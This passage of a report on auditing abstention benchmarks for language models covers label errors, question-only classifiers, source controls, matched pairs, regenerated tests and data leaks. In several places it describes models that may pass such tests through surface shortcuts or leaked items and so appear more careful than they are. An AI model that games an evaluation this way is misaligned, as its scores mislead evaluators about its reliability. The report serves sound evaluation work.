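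The size of the random sample depends on the precision needed. If about 7% of bait labels are wrong, estimating the rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence takes roughly 1.96² × 0.07 × 0.93 / 0.03² ≈ 280 bait items. A sample of 40 gives a much less precise estimate, as with the 40 never-examined questions, where 3 faulty queries gave an interval of 1.6% to 20.4%.

Corrections can also favour the models that helped find the errors. If an auditor reviews only the items on which one model disagreed with the label, every correction that agrees with that model raises its score, while wrong labels that match its replies remain. It is therefore better to flag items with models that aren't being compared, and to publish the original label, the correction and the supporting passage for each changed item. Zhang published all three for most of the 106 corrections to MMLongBench-Doc.

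## How do auditors find shortcuts and leaked items?

A model can pass an abstention test for the wrong reason even when the test's labels are correct. If every bait question contains an odd invented name, a model can abstain whenever a name looks odd, whether or not it could answer the question. The odd name is a shortcut, a surface feature that reveals the label. Leaked items cause a similar problem, because a model that saw the test questions and labels in training may repeat the labels.

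### A classifier that sees only the question

The basic audit is to train a simple classifier to predict each item's label from the question text alone, then test it on questions left out of training. If it does much better than guessing, the wording gives the label away. The classifier should be crude, such as a program that counts words, because a large language model might predict the label by using the fact that a named trial doesn't exist, which is knowledge rather than a shortcut.

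Meng and colleagues ran this audit on Know2Guess, their closed-book benchmark with 240 synthetic bait questions. Their classifier used one set of features made of three-to-five-character sequences and another made of single words and word pairs. It weighted each sequence by TF-IDF, which is higher when a sequence occurs often in a question but appears in few questions overall. A logistic regression then combined the weighted features into a probability that the question was bait.

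Meng and colleagues trained the classifier on the 120 development questions, 27 of them bait, and tested it once on the other 1,080. They had kept each template family, a group of bait questions built from the same pattern, within one set, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by remembering a template.

The test set has 213 bait questions and 867 answerable ones. The classifier's AUROC was 0.9825, which means that when each bait question is paired with each answerable one, the bait question got the higher score in about 98% of pairs. But at the default cutoff, a probability of 0.5, the classifier flagged only 97 of the 213 bait questions, a recall of 0.46.

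These results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every bait question scored 0.4 and every answerable question scored 0.3, the AUROC would be a perfect 1 and the recall at a cutoff of 0.5 would be zero. The classifier was trained on only 27 bait questions, from different templates, which may be why it rarely gave the new ones a probability above 0.5. It flagged no answerable questions, so the cutoff was stricter than necessary. The area under its precision-recall curve, roughly its average precision as the cutoff falls, was 0.949, compared with 0.20 for guessing. A lower cutoff would therefore have caught many more bait questions with few false alarms.

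| How the bait was made | Test questions | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name in an ordinary question | 85 | 31% |
| Unsupported combination | 75 | 51% |
| Missing information | 53 | 62% |

The words that most strongly indicated a bait question included "was", "observatory", "composer" and "festival", while "is", "and", "in" and "what" indicated an answerable one. Bait questions averaged 15.6 tokens and answerable questions about 19.8. Most of this gap comes from one group of answerable questions, which Meng and colleagues had lengthened by adding distractions. The most familiar answerable questions averaged 14.7 tokens.

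The two kinds of question unsurprisingly look different, since the answerable ones come from five public datasets and a program wrote the bait. It's less clear whether the tested models use the difference. Unlike the classifier, they hadn't trained on the 120 labelled examples. Three of the nine models never abstained on bait and one always did. The other five abstained most often on questions with missing information, which were also the easiest kind for the classifier. But some of those questions contain wording that shows the information is missing, such as a catalogue that "does not identify the lead editor", so a careful reader would abstain for the right reason. Four of the five also abstained more often on invented names than on unsupported combinations, the reverse of the classifier's order, which is weak evidence that they weren't relying on the same clues.

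Meng and colleagues conclude from this result that frequent abstention on their benchmark's bait questions doesn't prove self-knowledge, and they discourage reporting the abstention rate alone. A report should also give accuracy and unnecessary abstention on the answerable questions, the prompt, and the classifier's result for that version of the dataset.

### What automatic integrity checks can catch

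Know2Guess passed all of its automatic integrity checks, despite the classifier's result. Each check covers a narrow fault.

| Check and result | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No duplicate IDs or duplicate bait questions | Accidental repeats | The same question with a different invented name |
| No bait question identical to an answerable one | One question with two labels | Paraphrases |
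| No bait item with a stored answer | Leftover answers in the file | Answers that exist elsewhere |
| No template family in both development and test sets | Reuse of a known pattern | A style that all the templates share |
| No bait containing words such as "fictional" or "unpublished" | Blatant giveaways | Hints such as "without attribution" |
| No bait with a text similarity of 0.80 or more to an answerable question (highest: 0.33) | Near-copies | Bait that looks too different |

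A dataset can do well on the last check because of a flaw. An answerable question and a bait question that differ by one word should be very similar, so a highest similarity of 0.33 means that no bait question in Know2Guess closely resembles an answerable one.

### Question-only results on other datasets

*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* reports question-only results for three datasets. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, and TyDi QA has questions from speakers of 11 languages who didn't know the answers. The paper's table gives the percentage of questions that each method correctly classified as answerable or unanswerable from the supplied document.

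| Method | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing one label | 58.9 | 58.2 | 50.0 |
| Classifier with the question only | 72.7 | 70.2 | 63.0 |
| Model with the question and document | 82.5 | 79.4 | 94.1 |

On the first two datasets, a model given only the question achieves more than half of the full model's improvement over always choosing one label. On SQuAD 2.0 it achieves less than a third, which suggests that the crowdworkers largely succeeded in making their bait questions look like ordinary ones.

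The researchers read 50 Natural Questions items that both the question-only classifier and the full model had classified correctly. About a third were plainly vague or not valid questions. Others contained phrases such as "which of the following" with no options listed. Real users wrote these questions, so a model that abstains on them isn't necessarily exploiting a flaw in the test. A high question-only score is more worrying when the test's builders wrote the bait questions themselves.

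Auditors can also train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another with a different style of bait. The choice of dataset matters, since the word-based classifier did well on SelfAware but poorly on CREPE, two datasets from the section on over-confidence. Wagner tested a probe of Gemma 2 2B's hidden states, trained on SelfAware, where the unanswerable questions are often philosophical, on questions about real and invented countries. It scored an AUROC of 0.76, and training on the countries and testing on SelfAware gave 0.64. Both scores are well below the 0.98 within SelfAware, so only some of the signal survives a complete change of wording.

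### Controls for tests with a source

In an open-book test, the label should depend on the question and the source together. Three controls break that link in different places.

| Control | What the classifier or model receives | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | "How many patients withdrew?" | It predicts the label better than chance |
| Source only | The trial note without a question | It predicts the label better than chance |
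| Mismatched source | A question about the Oslo trial with a note on another trial | It still gives a definite answer |

The source-only control matters most when builders remove answers by editing the source. If every edited note contains "an undisclosed number", a classifier can learn that phrase and ignore the question.

The mismatched-source control tests whether a model uses the source. Suppose a model abstains on 90% of the bait questions and 10% of the answerable ones. After the auditor swaps the sources, none of the questions can be answered from its source, so a model that uses the source should abstain on nearly all of them. If it still abstains on 90% of one group and 10% of the other, it is relying on the wording of the questions.

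The new source should be similar to the old one but must not contain the answer. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of how distracting documents affect models, selects documents in a way that would suit this control. Its researchers search for documents on the same topic, have a model help reject any that probably contain the answer, and have a person check the rest. A program also rejects near-copies of the source and searches for the answer's exact words. That search would miss an answer a reader has to work out, such as a total of 212 patients from "half of the patients, 106". The question also has to name its trial, because almost any trial's report would answer "How many patients were enrolled?"

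*MuSiQue* (2021), whose questions need facts from several paragraphs, uses both a question-only and a source-only model as controls. Each answerable item has an unanswerable copy with the same question but with one necessary fact missing from its paragraphs. A model gets its answer score on the answerable item only if it correctly classifies both items as answerable or unanswerable.

Under this rule, a question-only model scores zero because it receives the same text twice, gives the same verdict both times, and so gets one wrong. A source-only model's score is harder to interpret, because a model can rarely answer without the question, even if the paragraphs reveal the label. Its accuracy on the labels alone would be a better check for clues in the paragraphs.

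### Remedies and what they cost

In a matched pair, the part both items share, either the question or the source, can't reveal the label. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, built 800 pairs from SQuAD 2.0, each with one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same paragraph. They shortened long paragraphs to 150 words, then checked that the answer was still at its stored offsets. An earlier version of the check only searched for the answer's words, so it could accept a copy elsewhere in the paragraph that didn't support the answer.

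They also made pairs of mathematics and programming questions, such as an ordinary division and a division by zero. A classifier that used only length had an AUROC of 0.498 on each set, almost exactly chance. A classifier given the text could still detect the zero, but that isn't a shortcut, because the zero makes the question unanswerable.

Changing only the source can introduce another clue. If unanswerable sources contain conflicting or irrelevant documents and answerable ones don't, a model can learn to abstain whenever documents conflict. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) describes a fix that uses three versions of each source: the supporting documents alone, the same documents with distractors, and the distractors alone. The model should answer with the first two and abstain with the third.

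Matching leaves fewer and less varied items because builders must discard any question for which they can't make every version. It also doesn't guarantee correct labels. *SELD* (2026) identifies MuSiQue questions that are officially unanswerable but whose complete answer still appears in the context. Some shortcuts may remain even in carefully matched sets. *MIRAGE* (2026), which has 100 matched pairs about charts and screenshots, labels each question with its risk of shortcuts from filenames, templates, wording and prior knowledge.

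Auditors can balance the length and wording of true and false answers by removing the items where these most reveal which answer is true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) did this for TruthfulQA, which pairs a true and a false answer to each question. Its classifier never saw the question and used only six features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negative words. It had an AUROC of 0.715, most of it due to negation. On HaluEval QA, another dataset of true and false answers, it reached 0.973, largely because the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

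Their program repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the pattern and retrained the classifier, then put back any pairs it could without exceeding a chosen limit. This lowered TruthfulQA's AUROC to 0.528 but left only 476 of its 790 pairs. Balancing negation also changes what the test contains, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and the natural true answer is often "no." Namjoo and colleagues warn that a low score covers only the features they measured and doesn't prove that a dataset is clean.

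One test of whether a shortcut affects behaviour used 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the style of TruthfulQA's true ones. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B's internal representations chose the true answer in 27% of these pairs after training on the full dataset and in 45% after training on the cleaned one, compared with 50% expected by chance. An equivalent check for an abstention test would use answerable questions written in the style of the bait, and bait written in the style of the answerable questions. If a model abstains based on a question's style rather than whether it is answerable, it is using the shortcut.

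Holding out whole template families keeps a model from being tested on templates it learned in training. But this requires many families, and Know2Guess's classifier still ranked bait almost perfectly after this precaution. Holding out an entire construction method, or using bait from another team, would be a stricter test, though each part of the data would then have fewer items.

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. But builders have to check the labels of every new batch of questions, and an easier batch can make a model look better than it is.

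### A theorem about fixed and regenerated tests

Muhamed and colleagues argue for fresh items with a theorem. RefusalBench's generators can produce a new test for each round of evaluation. Let g_t be the model's true average score on the kind of item that matters in round t. A fixed test estimates it from n items drawn once, at round 0, and a regenerated test draws m_t new items each time. The theorem limits the probability that the worst error over rounds 0 to T exceeds a tolerance ε:

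fixed test: P(worst error > ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2n × max(0, ε − Δ)²)

regenerated test: P(worst error > ε) ≤ sum over t of 2 × exp(−2 × m_t × ε²)

Here Δ is the drift, the largest difference between g_t and its value at round 0. The table uses a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 1,600 items per test, the size of RefusalBench's single-passage set.

| Test | Drift | Limit on the probability of a larger error |
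|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 points | 0.07% |
| Fixed | 3 points | 56% |
| Fixed | 5 points or more | No guarantee |
| Regenerated in each of 10 rounds | Any | 0.7% |

Adding items to a fixed test doesn't bring its error within the tolerance once the drift exceeds that tolerance. According to another result in the paper, if the drift is 10 points, the probability that the fixed test is off by more than 5 points is at least 99.9%.

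The mathematics is standard and correct, but it assumes that the generator's new items are independent of each other and of all earlier batches, and that they come from exactly the distribution the tester wants to measure. RefusalBench makes its 1,600 single-passage items from only 100 original questions, so many are closely related. If they carried only as much information as 100 independent items, the formula would give no guarantee at a 5-point tolerance, even for a single round.

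More importantly, g_t is the average score on the questions the generator produces. If the generator's edits have a recognisable style, every new batch has it too, and the theorem guarantees an accurate measurement of how well the model handles questions in that style. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model on the generator's output and overfit to its 176 edit instructions, but reply that the model would still have to apply what it learned to new source questions. This protects better than a fixed list of questions, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts.

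The theorem also doesn't really describe memorisation. It keeps the model's score on each item fixed and lets the distribution of items change, whereas training on leaked items raises the model's scores on those items. If the generator doesn't change and there is no drift, the formula gives the fixed test the lower limit, as the first and last rows show. A simpler, practical reason to use fresh items is that a model can't have memorised them.

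### Leaked items

A public test can enter training data through its own download page, a copy on another website or a paper that quotes it. A leak can teach a model the stored answers to answerable questions and teach it to decline the exact bait questions on the test. Learning to decline those questions lowers the model's false-answer rate on the test without making it more careful elsewhere.

Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training data, so Know2Guess tags each answerable question as having a low, medium or high contamination risk. The tag depends on how the source is phrased, how well known the subject is and how predictable the answer is. In the test set, 194 questions are tagged low, 142 medium and 531 high. Meng and colleagues leave the bait questions out of this analysis because a program wrote them and their tags would mean something different.

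If the tags identified memorised questions, we might expect models to do better on the high-risk ones. But high-risk and low-risk questions also differ in subject and format, so Meng and colleagues matched them in several ways before comparing them. In the table, "zone" is the benchmark's own grouping of answerable questions by how familiar they are and whether they have been reworded.

| Matched by | Questions per group | Qwen3.5-9B, high minus low | Mistral-Small-24B, high minus low |
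|---|---|---|---|
| Zone, subject and question type | 10 | +10 points | −10 points |
| Subject only | 105 | +9 points | +9 points |
| Zone only | 59 | −10 points | +42 points |

The strictest comparison has only ten questions in each group, so one answer changes a result by 10 percentage points. The looser comparisons give contradictory results because they don't control for other differences between the groups. Without matching, FLAN-T5-XL, an older model, got 45% of the low-risk questions right and 2% of the high-risk ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Meng and colleagues conclude that the tags can't show whether a model was trained on a particular question.

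A more direct test would compare a model's scores on published items with its scores on unpublished items made by the same procedure at the same time. If the tester assigned items to the two groups at random, clearly higher scores on the published items would suggest a leak.

### The release record

Later auditors can repeat these checks only if the builders publish enough detail. For a test with both span-grounded and refusal-bait questions, a useful record would contain:

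- the exact source texts, with a version and a hash for each, so that the offsets still point to the right words
- the questions, labels, answers and grading rules, with a log of corrections
- the code, prompts and random seeds that produced the items, and which items share a template or a source
- the exact version of each tested model, its settings and the full prompt
- every raw reply, along with the program or judge that graded it

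Know2Guess comes close to this for a closed-book test. Before scoring any model on the test set, Meng and colleagues computed hashes of the data, prompts, configurations and code. They accepted a set of replies only if its dataset hash matched and it covered all 1,080 questions. They also advise against combining results from files with different hashes in one leaderboard. Comparing hashes shows whether a file has changed, but it doesn't detect labels that were wrong from the start.

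Raw replies are particularly useful because others can regrade them after finding a wrong label or a faulty judge, without paying to run the models again. The items need saving too, since the code may not recreate them. Du and Hu can rebuild their SQuAD pairs exactly from a script and a seed, but not their mathematics questions, because the language model that wrote those gives different output each time.

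Publishing all of this makes the items more likely to end up in training data. Meng and colleagues suggest a public set for development and auditing, and a hidden test that a trusted organisation refreshes from recent sources and releases after a delay. Until the hidden test is released, outsiders can't check its labels or look for shortcuts in it.
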